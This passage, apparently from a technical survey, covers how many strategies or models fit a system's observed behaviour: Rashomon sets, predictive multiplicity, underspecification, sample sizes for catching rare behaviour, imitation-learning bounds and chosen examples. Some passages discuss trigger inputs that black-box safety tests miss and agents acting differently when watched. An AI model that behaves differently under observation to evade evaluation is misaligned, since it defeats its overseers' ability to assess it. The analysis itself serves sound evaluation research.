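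In that example, chance sends the system down one of M branches, and every action earns the same reward, so every strategy is optimal. The stated class has M candidates, each taking an unusual action only on its own branch. With 1,024 branches, the capacity is 10 bits. If the environment, rewards and radius stay the same but the system may take the unusual action on any combination of branches, there are 2^1024 candidates. Any two of them are too far apart here for one reference strategy to cover both, so the capacity is at least 1,024 bits.

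### Counting only the optimal strategies

An observer who knows that a system performs as well as possible can rule out every strategy that performs worse. The number left depends on how many strategies tie for the best performance.

On a grid of N by N squares, a shortest route from the top left corner to the bottom right takes N − 1 steps right and N − 1 steps down, in any order. The number of routes is the number of ways to choose which of the 2(N − 1) steps go right:

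C(2(N − 1), N − 1) = (2(N − 1))! / ((N − 1)!)²

This gives 20 routes for N = 4 and 3,432 for N = 8. Each extra row and column multiplies the number by nearly four once the grid is large. (How many queries it takes to find out which route a system follows is a separate matter.)

A strategy specifies an action in every square, including those the system's route avoids. On the 4 by 4 grid, it chooses one of four directions to try in each of the 15 squares other than the destination. A shortest route from the top left corner uses six of these squares. The other nine can hold any action, so each of the 20 shortest routes fits 4^9 = 262,144 strategies, for a total of 5,242,880. If the system also has to take a shortest route from every other square, the nine squares outside the last row and column have two good moves each and the remaining six have one, which leaves 2^9 = 512 strategies. The count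 is therefore 20, 512 or about five million, depending on what an optimal strategy has to do and which differences between strategies count.

Unreached squares account for most of the five million. Irrelevant choices also create ties. If the traveller on the grid could switch a lamp on or off at each of the six steps without affecting the route, every route would come in 2^6 = 64 versions. Symmetry is another common source of ties. Karabulut and Braun give an example with twelve interchangeable agents. If only the number of agents taking each action matters, eight agents can take one action and four the other in 495 ways, all with the same outcome.

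Some of these ties are easier to break than others. If every step on the grid took a slightly different random time, one route would almost certainly be the fastest, although many others would be nearly as fast. The lamp would still be irrelevant, and so would the moves chosen on squares off the fastest route. Small changes to the score can therefore remove ties between routes without revealing what the system does in states it never reaches.

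### When a harder task leaves fewer strategies

Within a fixed class of strategies, adding a requirement can never increase the number that qualify. Murase and Baek give exact counts for the prisoner's dilemma. They call a strategy efficient if two players who both use it keep cooperating despite rare mistakes, and defensible if its user never does worse in the long run than the opponent. Among the 65,536 strategies that remember two rounds, 7,639 are efficient and 2,144 are defensible, but only eight are both. If the two properties were unrelated, about 250 strategies would have both, so the overlap is small because the requirements conflict as well as because each is strict.

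With three rounds of memory, 7,018,265,885,034 strategies meet the same two requirements. They make up a smaller share of their class than before, about one in 2.6 million instead of one in 8,192, but the class is 2^48 times larger. A third requirement, to do strictly better than an opponent who always cooperates, still leaves about 4.3 trillion. The remaining strategies all agree in only four of the 64 situations that a player can remember. They cooperate after three rounds of mutual cooperation, and they defect in three situations where the opponent has defected three times in a row. Knowing that a player meets all three requirements provides about 22 of the 64 bits needed to specify its strategy, but only four of those bits are actions that an observer could predict outright. The rest are constraints that link actions in different situations.

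A task can also become harder because it gets larger, and it may then have more optimal strategies. Hernández-Orallo suggests calling an environment easy if many simple policies achieve good results in it, and judges difficulty from the whole distribution of results across policies. A simpler calculation for the grid compares the number of shortest routes with the number of all move sequences of the same length. On the 4 by 4 grid, 20 of the 4,096 sequences of six moves are shortest routes, or about one in 205. On the 8 by 8 grid, there are 3,432 shortest routes, but they make up only about one in 78,000 sequences of fourteen moves. The larger grid is therefore much harder to solve by random guessing, but knowing that a system solved it leaves more routes the system could have taken.

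An obstacle can increase the number of optimal solutions if it rules out the previous best one. Suppose two houses are three blocks apart on the same street in a large street grid. There is one shortest route. If the city closes the middle block, the shortest route becomes five blocks long, and there are eight routes of that length.

Researchers who compare neural networks with brains call the opposite tendency the *contravariance principle*: for a network of fixed size, harder tasks leave fewer solutions, and these are more alike. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) gives a mathematical version for the internal workings of networks. It measures a task's difficulty at one layer by the fewest units a network of the given design can use there and still solve the task. The first theorem concerns two networks whose internal values at two neighbouring layers already match up to a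 linear transformation. If the task requires m units in a layer of d, and both networks meet the theorem's conditions on how they use their units, at least a fraction m/d of the first network's units in that layer must correspond one to one with units in the second.

The theorem guarantees counterparts for a smaller share of units as a layer grows. If a task requires 90 units, the guarantee covers 90 per cent of a layer of 100, but only 9 per cent of a layer of 1,000. The theorem also assumes substantial similarity between networks in order to prove further similarity. Yamins and Nayebi weaken that assumption in a second set of theorems, which require similarity only at the last layer, and conclude that hard tasks do not have many minimal solutions. Their results support the contravariance principle for networks with little spare capacity, but do not extend it to systems with far more units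 than their tasks require.

*Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026), a paper on how the body controls movement, raises a different objection, that the number of solutions matters less than how different they are, so a few very different solutions can leave a system more room to vary than many nearly identical ones. On the grid, swapping a step right with the step down that follows it changes only one square of a route, so many of the 3,432 routes are close neighbours. The two routes along opposite edges, however, share only their endpoints. Someone who needs to know roughly where a traveller will be could treat close neighbours as one route but would still have to tell the two edge routes apart.

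## Measuring how many trained models fit the same data equally well

Most of the strategies in these counts would perform so badly that no developer would deploy them. An observer of a trained system usually knows that it scored well on some test cases, and can restrict the candidates to models that would score about as well. Researchers have mostly studied such sets of models for classifiers, which give one answer per case, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. A classifier is a strategy with a horizon of one step, but Gross and colleagues extended the idea of these sets to longer tasks.

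### The Rashomon set and its size

Suppose F is a class of models, D is the data and L(f, D) is the loss of model f, for example the share of cases it gets wrong. L* is the lowest loss that any model in F achieves. Parikh (2026), in *Why are there many equally good models?*, defines the Rashomon set for a tolerance ε as

R(ε, F, D) = {f ∈ F : L(f, D) ≤ L* + ε}.

A tolerance of zero gives the compatible set if D records a system's outputs and at least one candidate matches all of them. In practice, D usually consists of facts about the world, and the system may get some of them wrong.

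Papers define the tolerance differently. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) adds it to the best error rate, as Parikh does. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) multiplies the best score by 1 + ε, where ε is the tolerance. If the best model is wrong in 32.7 per cent of cases, a tolerance of 1 per cent allows error rates up to 33.7 per cent under the first definition and 33.03 per cent under the second.

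The *Rashomon ratio* is the size of the Rashomon set divided by the size of the whole class. For example, there are 1,024 ways to answer yes or no in ten cases, and 56 of them contain at most two mistakes, so the ratio for a tolerance of 0.2 is 5.5 per cent. For models with continuous weights, researchers compare volumes instead of counts. Even a tiny ratio can leave many models if the class is enormous. *Rashomon Capacity* (Hsu and Calmon, 2022) estimated ratios of almost zero for neural networks with millions of weights, yet still found good networks that contradicted one another.

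### How much the good models disagree

Marx and colleagues measure disagreement from a baseline model h₀, normally the one a developer would deploy. *Ambiguity* is the share of cases in which at least one good model contradicts the baseline. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of cases in which any single good model contradicts it. For n cases and a set S of good models,

ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ max over h in S of 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

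discrepancy = max over h in S of (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Suppose ten people apply for loans. The first five would repay (+) and the other five would not (−). Three models each make two mistakes.

| Applicant | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | + | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − | − |
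| Model A (baseline) | − | − | + | + | + | − | − | − | − | − |
| Model B | + | − | − | + | + | − | − | − | − | − |
| Model C | + | + | + | − | + | + | − | − | − | − |

B's predictions differ from A's for applicants 1 and 3, and C's differ from A's for applicants 1, 2, 4 and 6. The discrepancy is 40 per cent because switching models changes at most four of the ten predictions. The ambiguity is 50 per cent because five predictions, those for applicants 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, depend on which model the lender picks.

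Two yes-or-no models can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so discrepancy cannot exceed twice the baseline's error rate plus ε. A and C reach this limit because they have no mistakes in common. Ambiguity can exceed it. If the set contained all 45 models that make exactly two mistakes, discrepancy would still be 40 per cent but ambiguity would be 100 per cent.

Marx and colleagues computed both measures for linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold. For each person in the data, they used an optimisation program to search for the most accurate linear classifier that reversed the baseline's prediction. The person counted towards the ambiguity if this classifier's error rate was within the tolerance. In the COMPAS data, which record whether defendants in the United States were arrested again, the ambiguity was 44 per cent and the discrepancy 17 per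 cent at a tolerance of one percentage point. Across eight such datasets, the ambiguity ranged from 4 to 53 per cent. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) shows that the two measures can rank datasets differently, and that both depend on which performance score defines the set.

Many classifiers give probabilities instead of a plain yes or no. Two models that put an applicant's chance of repaying at 49 and 51 per cent almost agree, but a cut-off at 50 per cent turns their answers into opposite decisions. Hsu and Calmon therefore measure the spread of the probabilities themselves. Their *Rashomon capacity* for a case x is

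m(x) = 2^C(x), where C(x) = max over w of min over q of Σₕ w(h) · KL(h(x) ‖ q).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how far one set of probabilities is from another. The weights w set how much each model counts, and q is the set of probabilities closest on average to the models' probabilities. The capacity is calculated using the weights that maximize the spread. It equals 1 if all the models give identical probabilities, and equals the number of possible answers if, for each answer, some model is certain of it.

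The models at 49 and 51 per cent have a capacity of 1.0002. Two models at 10 and 90 per cent have a capacity of only 1.44, so a modest figure can hide a sharp conflict, as Hsu and Calmon acknowledge. (Shihab and colleagues use the same name for something else, their count of policies with different occupancy measures.)

A larger set does not necessarily contain more disagreement. Three models that predict 45, 50 and 60 per cent have a lower capacity than two that predict 10 and 85 per cent. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that shuffling the training data and randomly switching off a network's units during training generally produced larger Rashomon sets, but the predictions in them stayed fairly consistent.

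### Finding the members of the set

Xin and colleagues listed every member of the Rashomon set for small decision trees. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, each depending on the previous answer, and ends in a prediction. *ArborEnum* (2026) cites a count of about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees of depth four for only 20 yes-or-no features, which is too many to check one by one.

The TreeFARMS program scores a tree by its error rate plus a small penalty for each end point. It builds trees piece by piece and works out the best score that each unfinished tree could still achieve. If that score is too poor, the program discards the unfinished tree and any tree that could grow from it. On a small benchmark called Monk2, TreeFARMS found about 100 million trees within 10 per cent of the best score in 46 seconds. A method that samples trees at random found 488 different ones. On the COMPAS data,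 with a lower penalty, about 10¹² trees were within 15 per cent of the best score.

These totals count trees, and two trees that apply the same tests in a different order can make the same prediction in every case. A trillion trees may therefore represent far fewer strategies. The list also covers only trees of the permitted kind, so it excludes any neural network that performs just as well.

Newer programs have made enumeration more practical. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) describes one that lists trees from best to worst, so a user can stop at any point. *ArborEnum* handles features such as age or income without first reducing them to yes-or-no questions, and its lists are complete for many datasets. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) describes a program that is faster but doesn't guarantee a complete list. On a dataset of 5,000 cases, PRAXIS took 35 seconds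 and found more than a million trees better than the best one from RESPLIT, a rival method.

For neural networks, researchers usually collect a sample of good models by training the same network repeatedly with different random seeds. This shows how much a developer's choice of seed matters, but it can miss models that training rarely produces. Varying other training settings can also miss a lot. When Marx and colleagues trained 1,100 linear classifiers on the COMPAS data with a standard method and different settings, they found an ambiguity of only 10 per cent and a discrepancy of 7 per cent, compared with 44 and 17 per cent from the exact search.

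To find disagreement among networks that fit equally well, Hsu and Calmon adjust a trained network's weights to raise the probability of a chosen answer in one case, stopping when the overall loss exceeds the limit. This revealed more disagreement than training 100 networks with different seeds. The search can still miss models within the loss limit, so it gives only a minimum for the disagreement. It may also find models that ordinary training would never produce, so it is a better guide to what an equally good model could do than to what the next one will probably do.

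### Equal test scores and different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that models with the same test score can behave very differently when their inputs change. They call a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on new cases similar to the training data.

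One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic. Early on, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/d, where β measures how fast infected people pass it on and d is how many days they stay infectious. The early figures reveal only this difference. A disease with β = 0.3 and d = 10 grows at a rate of 0.2 a day, as does one with β = 0.7 and d = 2. But at the peak of the epidemic, 30 per cent of the population will be infected at once with the ten-day disease, compared with less than 5 per cent for the two-day disease.

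D'Amour and colleagues also trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Random errors on 50,000 images would alone produce a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points. A copy's score on ordinary images poorly predicted its score on pixelated ones.

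For 113 types of object, pairs of copies also disagreed on 25 per cent of the ordinary test images and 51 per cent of the images in ObjectNet, which shows objects in more varied settings. Some of this increase is unsurprising, since average accuracy on ObjectNet was only 26 per cent and models that make more mistakes can disagree more often.

Recent speech-recognition systems built on language models show the same pattern. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compares six copies of a system trained with different seeds. Their word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings from the same source as the training data, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection. Three copies of a system with an eight-billion-parameter model differed by up to 0.06 and 2.66 points, respectively.

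Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, found conflicting predictions on familiar data too. They trained 1,500 networks to classify medical images, in groups of 50 that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. The share of cases in which the diagnosis depended on those weights ranged from 1.2 per cent for one group trained on blood cells to 50 per cent for one trained on breast ultrasounds. Almost all the models within a group were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy, but this is a looser standard than D'Amour and colleagues had in practice. Accuracy in one ultrasound group varied by up to 16 per cent, and a larger test might have separated the good models from the bad. Larger networks disagreed less when they were also more accurate, but extra size made little difference when accuracy stayed the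 same.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that copies of a language model trained with different random seeds gave to the next word or part of a word. Early in training, the copies became less alike for a time even though all of them were getting better at prediction. Copies of the larger models later became more alike again, while copies of the smallest ended up about as far apart as they had started. Disagreement was greatest on rare words. The trend with size is encouraging, but the largest of these models had only 410 million parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems, so the results are weak evidence of how closely two copies of a leading system would agree.

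Seeds can also affect safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes giving several language models the same further training five times each, with different seeds. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score of a one-billion-parameter Llama model ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. The five copies belong to the same Rashomon set only if they did their intended task about equally well.

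### Whether more data would help

Parikh divides the causes of the Rashomon effect into statistical, structural and procedural ones. More data of the same kind removes only the statistical causes.

| Cause | Type | Does more data of the same kind remove it? | What else could reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few cases or noisy outcomes | Statistical | Yes | Less noisy measurements |
| A training problem with several equally good solutions | Structural | No | Different data or further assumptions |
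| Important variables that nobody measured | Structural | No | Experiments, new measurements or further assumptions |
| Training that fails to find the best model | Procedural | No | Better algorithms or more computation |
| A restricted class that leaves out the best model | Procedural | No | A broader class |

Even for statistical causes, whether more data narrows the set of models depends on the tolerance, ε. If ε stays at one percentage point, models within one point of the best remain in the set however much data there is. Hsu and Calmon suggest basing the tolerance on the uncertainty in the measured loss, which usually shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n test cases, so quadrupling the number of cases would halve the tolerance.

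Some models that fit the same data equally well use the same strategy, such as networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units. Others use different strategies that happen to agree on the available data. Training the copies of ResNet-50 on more ordinary photographs would do little to determine how they treat pixelated ones, but training them on some pixelated photographs might help.

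### A resource or a source of arbitrary decisions

Cynthia Rudin, Lesia Semenova and colleagues see a large Rashomon set as an opportunity, because it often contains a model simple enough for people to understand. As Parikh summarises their argument, noisy outcomes make complicated models less reliable on new cases, so developers turn to simpler classes of models. In a simpler class, a larger share of the models tends to perform nearly as well as the best one. They conclude that for many problems with tabular data, developers can use an interpretable model without giving up accuracy. On one set of credit records, logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the features, ranked borrowers slightly better than a neural network (0.801 against 0.792, where 1 is a perfect ranking).

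Other researchers worry more about the people whose treatment depends on an arbitrary choice. Someone may stay in jail or go undiagnosed because a developer used one random seed instead of another. The burden can also be uneven. In data on rearrest for violent crime, Marx and colleagues found that good linear classifiers gave conflicting predictions for 72.9 per cent of African-American defendants and 37.2 per cent of white defendants. Selecting for fairness doesn't necessarily narrow the choice to one model. When they ranked the good COMPAS models by how similar their accuracy was across ethnic groups, 102 were still within 1 per cent of the best.

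Removing all the variation could do harm as well. If every lender uses the same model, an applicant it wrongly rejects cannot get a loan from any of them, and Ganesh and colleagues note that deliberate randomness can reduce this problem. Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, doubt that a large Rashomon set will deliver such benefits in practice. When qualified people outnumber places, there are many equally good ways to allocate the places, but the good models that developers find may all reject the same people.

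The two camps overlap. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) treat conflicting predictions as a problem and offer three ways to reduce them: correcting outliers that no good model can predict, fixing biases that affect groups of similar cases, and reconciling pairs of models that disagree. Developers can then train a single interpretable model on the reconciled predictions.

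These benefits require someone who can choose or change the model. An observer who has to explain a system already in use gains much less. Finding an equally accurate simple tree shows that the tree could replace the system, but not that the system follows the same rule.

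## Drawing conclusions from a sample the observer did not choose

An observer who has to explain a system already in use often cannot choose the evidence. Suppose a warehouse robot has made thousands of delivery runs, and an outsider receives recordings of twenty. A computer may have drawn the twenty at random from the log, an engineer may have picked them to teach new staff how the robot behaves, or a salesperson may have picked them for a promotional video.

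If the robot never acts at random, the same twenty recordings rule out the same strategies no matter who picked them, because that depends only on what the recordings contain. But who picked them affects what the outsider can conclude about the other runs. If the recordings were drawn at random, the outsider can use them to estimate how often something happens. If an engineer picked them to inform the outsider, the absence of an important exception is evidence that there isn't one, since the engineer would have included it. That absence means very little if a salesperson picked the recordings, because a salesperson would have left the exception out.

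### The chance of missing a rare behaviour

Suppose the robot blocks a fire door in a fraction ε of its runs, and the runs are independent. The chance that one random run does not show this is 1 − ε, so the chance that none of *m* runs shows it is

(1 − ε)^*m*.

To reduce the chance of missing the behaviour to η, the observer needs at least ln η / ln(1 − ε) runs, where ε is the chance that it occurs in any one run. If the robot blocks the door in an average of one run in 1,000, the observer needs 2,995 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it and 4,603 for 99 per cent. The first case takes 1,000 runs to appear on average, but an observer who stops at 1,000 has a 37 per cent chance of seeing none.

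If a robot blocks a door in at least one run in 1,000, an observer has less than a 5 per cent chance of watching 2,995 runs without seeing a blocked door. An observer who sees none still can't rule out a frequency of one run in 2,000, which would mean 500 blocked doors in a million runs. The calculation assumes that the observer recognises every blocked door. Someone who notices only half of them needs 5,990 runs to draw the same conclusion.

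These figures are for one behaviour, but a strategy may contain many. If the robot has 100 quirks, each with a frequency of 0.001, a sample of 2,995 runs will miss about five of them on average.

### Many steps but few trials

A log of 100 robot runs with 1,000 steps each contains 100,000 steps, but the steps are not independent trials. Suppose the robot behaves strangely only on a wet floor, and the floor is wet throughout one run in a hundred. The log then contains 100 chances to see a wet floor, and the probability that none of the runs has one is 0.99^100, or 37 per cent. An observer who treated every step as a separate trial would put that probability below one in 10^436.

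In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out that longer runs contain more information but, in the worst case, don't make predictions of a system's actions more accurate, because the steps in a run depend on one another. This is true even with only two candidate policies.

A long log may also cover few states. Gross and colleagues' taxi policy never reached most of its states, so no log of its ordinary work could show what it would do there. If the system and its environment are deterministic and every run starts the same way, later runs repeat the first and add no information.

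### When testing differs from use

A random sample of tests supports conclusions about the test conditions. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car that is rarely tested in snow but whose owner lives where it snows constantly. Snow is a possible trigger, a kind of input on which the car might behave differently than usual.

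Suppose the trigger has a frequency of at most ε in testing and at least δ in use. Let L be the difference between the average loss on trigger inputs and on other inputs, where loss runs from 0 to 1. After *m* random tests, every method of estimating the car's average loss in use has a worst-case expected error of at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^*m*.

The proof compares two cars.

1. A safe car and an unsafe car behave identically except in snow. Somebody tosses a fair coin and gives the tester one of them.
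2. With probability at least (1 − ε)^*m*, none of the tests involves snow. Both cars then produce the same record, so the tester has to give the same estimate for both.
3. The cars' true losses in use differ by at least δL. Any single estimate is therefore wrong by at least δL/2 for one of the cars.
4. The tester has that car half the time, which gives an expected error of at least ½ × δL/2 × (1 − ε)^*m*. The error for the worse of the two cars cannot be smaller than this average.

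The argument supports a bound twice as large. For any estimate, the errors for the two cars add up to at least δL, so they average at least δL/2 whenever the records are the same.

If snow occurs in one test in 1,000 but in half of all drives in use, and raises the average loss by 0.4, the two cars' true losses differ by 0.2. Srivastava's bound is 0.045 after 100 tests and 0.0025 after 2,995. If the tests never include snow, the bound stays at 0.05 regardless of the number of tests.

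The proof requires that the tests be independent, that the two cars behave exactly alike outside snow, and that the tester have no data from actual use and no prior reason to exclude either car. An engineer who knew that this design handles snow like rain could do better. Srivastava also assumes that the cars' outputs always differ on trigger inputs, but this only helps the tester, so the bound holds without it. A separate bound covers testers who choose their inputs. Even a tester who sees the car fail in snow cannot calculate its average loss in use without knowing how often its owner will drive in snow.

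### How many recordings it takes to copy a system

Researchers in *imitation learning* study how to copy a system, called the expert, from recordings of its actions. The copy usually counts as a success if it earns nearly as much reward as the expert, even if it follows a different strategy.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) considers a task with S states, H steps and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The expert may use a different rule at every step. The learner sees N independent runs of the expert, copies the expert's action wherever those runs show one, and acts arbitrarily elsewhere. If the expert never acts at random, the learner's total reward falls short of the expert's by at most about SH²/N on average.

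The formula for missing a rare behaviour explains this result. If a state comes up at a given step with probability *p*, the chance that it is missing from all N recordings is (1 − *p*)^N. On average, the state adds *p*(1 − *p*)^N to the chance that the copy meets an unfamiliar state at that step, which is at most 1/(*e*N), where *e* is about 2.718. Summing over S states and H steps gives a chance of at most SH/(*e*N) for a whole run, and a copy that meets an unfamiliar state can lose at most H points. With 100 states, 50 steps and 100,000 recordings, the average shortfall is less than one point out of 50. Doubling the number of steps can quadruple the shortfall, because the copy has more chances to meet an unfamiliar state and more points to lose each time.

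Rajaraman and colleagues also prove that no learner can do better in the worst case by more than a constant factor, even if it can question the expert during its own runs. But knowing how the environment responds to each action reduces the dependence on the horizon from H² to at most H^1.5.

The learner's possible copies are the strategies that fit the recordings, and the bound covers all of them. If 1,000 of the 5,000 combinations of state and step never appear in the recordings, and there are four actions, 4^1000 strategies fit. Rajaraman and colleagues note that all of these are equally likely given the data if the expert never acts at random, because the probability of a run does not depend on what the expert would do in states the run does not visit. The recordings can therefore be enough to match the expert's score even though they leave a fifth of its strategy undetermined.

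Foster and colleagues showed that the H² is not inevitable. If the expert uses the same rule at every step, seeing its action in a state at step 3 also reveals its action there at step 40. For a finite class Π that contains the expert, they prove that the shortfall is at most

8R ln(2|Π|/η) / *n*

with probability 1 − η, where R is the largest possible total reward and *n* is the number of runs. The horizon does not appear explicitly. When each step can earn a point, R equals H and the shortfall grows in proportion to the horizon. If the expert can also use a separate rule at every step, ln |Π| grows with H as well, which brings back H².

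The number of runs that is enough to keep the shortfall below a given level is thus roughly proportional to the number of bits in the class. If the ten-feature system, whose class has 2,048 bits, earns a total reward between 0 and 1, about 114,000 runs are enough to guarantee with 95 per cent confidence that a copy's average reward is within 0.1 of the system's, whether a run lasts ten steps or ten thousand. The guarantee is weaker for experts that act at random, because their copies' shortfall may shrink only in proportion to 1/√*n*, so halving it can take four times as many runs.

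*Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) describes a further difficulty with continuous actions, such as steering angles. A copy may never reproduce the expert's exact angle, so counting exact matches no longer measures success well.

In *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, Li and Zhang (2024) labelled only one state from each run with the expert's action. On several of their simulated robot tasks, which had 1,000 steps per run, this did as well as or better than copying from consecutive states and used half as many labels. Spreading the labels over many runs probably helped, but the labelled states also came from the learner's own runs, which is a separate advantage.

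### When the recordings contain mistakes

All these bounds assume that the recordings show the strategy the observer cares about. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers an expert whose action comes from noise with probability η at each step. The learner's goal is to do as well as the expert would without the noise. In the worst case, the number of recordings needed grows in proportion to (1 − η)^−(H+2), even if the learner is given an exact description of the noise.

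Counting the runs without noise gives a rough explanation. If 10 per cent of actions are noisy, about one run in 194 is free of noise over 50 actions, and about one in 38,000 over 100. If a single mistake leads the system away from the states that matter, only these clean runs show what it does in those states. One experiment trained a small language model to add 31 numbers step by step, using an expert that had a 20 per cent chance of making its first error at each token and wrote only noise after that error. When the model learned only from recordings of the expert, it still failed completely after more than a million examples.

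If the learner does not know what the noise is like, it may be unable to identify the clean strategy. A system that turns left 60 per cent of the time and right 40 per cent might be choosing at random, or its strategy might be to always turn left, with noise sometimes sending it right. Sriraman and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that the clean expert never acts at random and that the noise is limited and does not concentrate too heavily on any one action.

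### Equal scores without the same strategy

In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) built a task in which the number of optimal policies grows exponentially with the number of states. They compared two learners that could query the expert. DAgger learns to copy the expert's actions, while OVI estimates how much reward each action leads to and chooses accordingly. OVI matched the expert's score with far fewer queries but got no closer to the expert's strategy, as the distance between its runs and the expert's stayed the same throughout. DAgger's score improved more slowly, but its runs became more like the expert's.

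However, matching the expert's score from recordings alone can require more runs as the number of states grows. Viano and colleagues prove that this can happen even if the learner has narrowed the expert's value function (the future reward that follows each action) down to two candidates.

In a single-step task, a learner may not need to assume anything about how the expert chooses. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) considers questions with several correct answers. It makes assumptions about what counts as correct but allows the expert's policy to be arbitrary. A learner can then learn to give correct answers without knowing which ones the expert prefers.

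### Examples chosen to inform

A helpful person can convey a strategy with far fewer examples than a random sample would need. Suppose a heater switches on below a threshold temperature and off at or above it. The observer knows this rule but not the threshold, and temperatures are whole numbers with 100 possible values. If the threshold is 18 degrees, two examples, on at 17 and off at 18, are enough to identify it. If examples were drawn at random, with all temperatures equally likely, it would take 150 on average to see both.

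The two examples form a *teaching set*, a set of inputs and outputs that only one strategy in the class fits. The *teaching dimension* of a class is the size of the smallest teaching set for its hardest-to-teach member. For the heater, it is two.

The teaching dimension can also be very large. The simple light has 1,048,576 rivals, each set off by its own sequence of twenty presses. A teacher can teach any rival with one example, the sequence that sets it off. To teach the simple light, the teacher has to show all 1,048,576 sequences, because each rules out only one rival. An observer who trusts the teacher to mention exceptions could stop much sooner, but would be relying on the teacher's honesty and knowledge as well as on the examples.

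A teaching set identifies a strategy only if the observer assumes the right class of strategies. If the heater could follow any list of on and off settings for the 100 temperatures, 2^98 strategies would fit the same two examples.

### How well people predict an agent from examples

In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019), Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues treated the choice of examples as a teaching problem and tested the chosen examples on 147 people. One agent chose among four drug treatments for a simulated HIV patient, based on six blood measurements. Another moved around a grid of coloured tiles. Each participant saw 12 decisions by the first agent or 24 by the second, then predicted what the same agent would do in nine other situations.

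A program chose the examples in each summary to suit one of two kinds of reader. The first expects the agent to act similarly in similar situations, while the second works out the agent's goal and then plans a route to it.

| Task | Summary for comparing situations | Summary for inferring a goal | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating the patient | 45% correct | 33% correct | 25% correct |
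| Moving on the grid | 38% correct | 37% correct | 20% correct |

People did better than chance but were wrong more often than right. Computer programs that read the summaries in the intended way scored 67 to 78 per cent on the patient and 78 to 100 per cent on the grid, so the examples contained much more information than people extracted. The programs scored only 11 to 22 per cent on the grid when they got the summary meant for the other kind of reader.

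On the grid, the 20 people who described inferring a goal were right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for the 11 who described comparing situations. The groups were small and people may not report their reasoning accurately, but this gap was much larger than the gap between the two summaries. Some participants explained the agent's moves by its position on the screen, although the instructions said that only the colours mattered, so they were considering strategies that the teacher had already ruled out.

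*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022) reports a test in which people watched ten episodes of an agent starting in one room, then had to pick out the same agent's behaviour when it started in another. Those who had seen random episodes were right 4 per cent of the time. The figure was 15 per cent for episodes built around critical states, where the choice of action matters most, and 36 per cent for counterfactual episodes, which put the agent in states it would not normally reach.

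Each group had only ten people, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, 4 per cent is worse than guessing unless a question has at least 25 options, which suggests that ordinary episodes may have misled people. When people only had to predict whether the agent would succeed from a new starting point, their accuracy ranged from 63 to 69 per cent, and the choice of episodes made little difference. They could apparently judge an agent's chances of success without being able to recognise how it would act.

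### Examples chosen to impress

The formula for the chance of missing a rare failure also gives the chance of recording a rare success. If a robot completes a difficult delivery in only 1 per cent of its attempts, a salesperson who films 299 attempts has a 95 per cent chance of recording at least one success. Viewers who see that success can conclude that the robot can make the delivery under those conditions, which rules out any strategy that would always fail. They cannot estimate its success rate unless they also know how many attempts the salesperson filmed and how the clips were chosen.

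A system can also shape the sample by acting differently when others are watching. In *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings*, Clifton (2021) notes that agents sometimes deliberately act so that their private information can't be identified. His main example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a pot of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing.

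Suppose a responder rejects every offer below 20 per cent of the pot. It may do so mostly because it dislikes unfair offers, or mostly to build a reputation that will bring better offers later. In Clifton's model, the dislike accounts for 15 of the 20 percentage points in the first case and 5 in the second. Both explanations fit every game in which a reputation could be useful. But in a game that both players know is the last, the responder would reject offers below 15 per cent in the first case and only those below 5 per cent in the second.

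A proposer who thinks the second explanation is 90 per cent likely does best to offer just over 5 per cent of the pot. This earns about 85.5 per cent on average, slightly more than the 85 per cent from a safe offer of just over 15 per cent. If the first explanation is correct, the responder rejects the lower offer and the proposer gets nothing. Watching more of the earlier games would not have helped the proposer avoid this.

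## Choosing questions adaptively, and when that does not help

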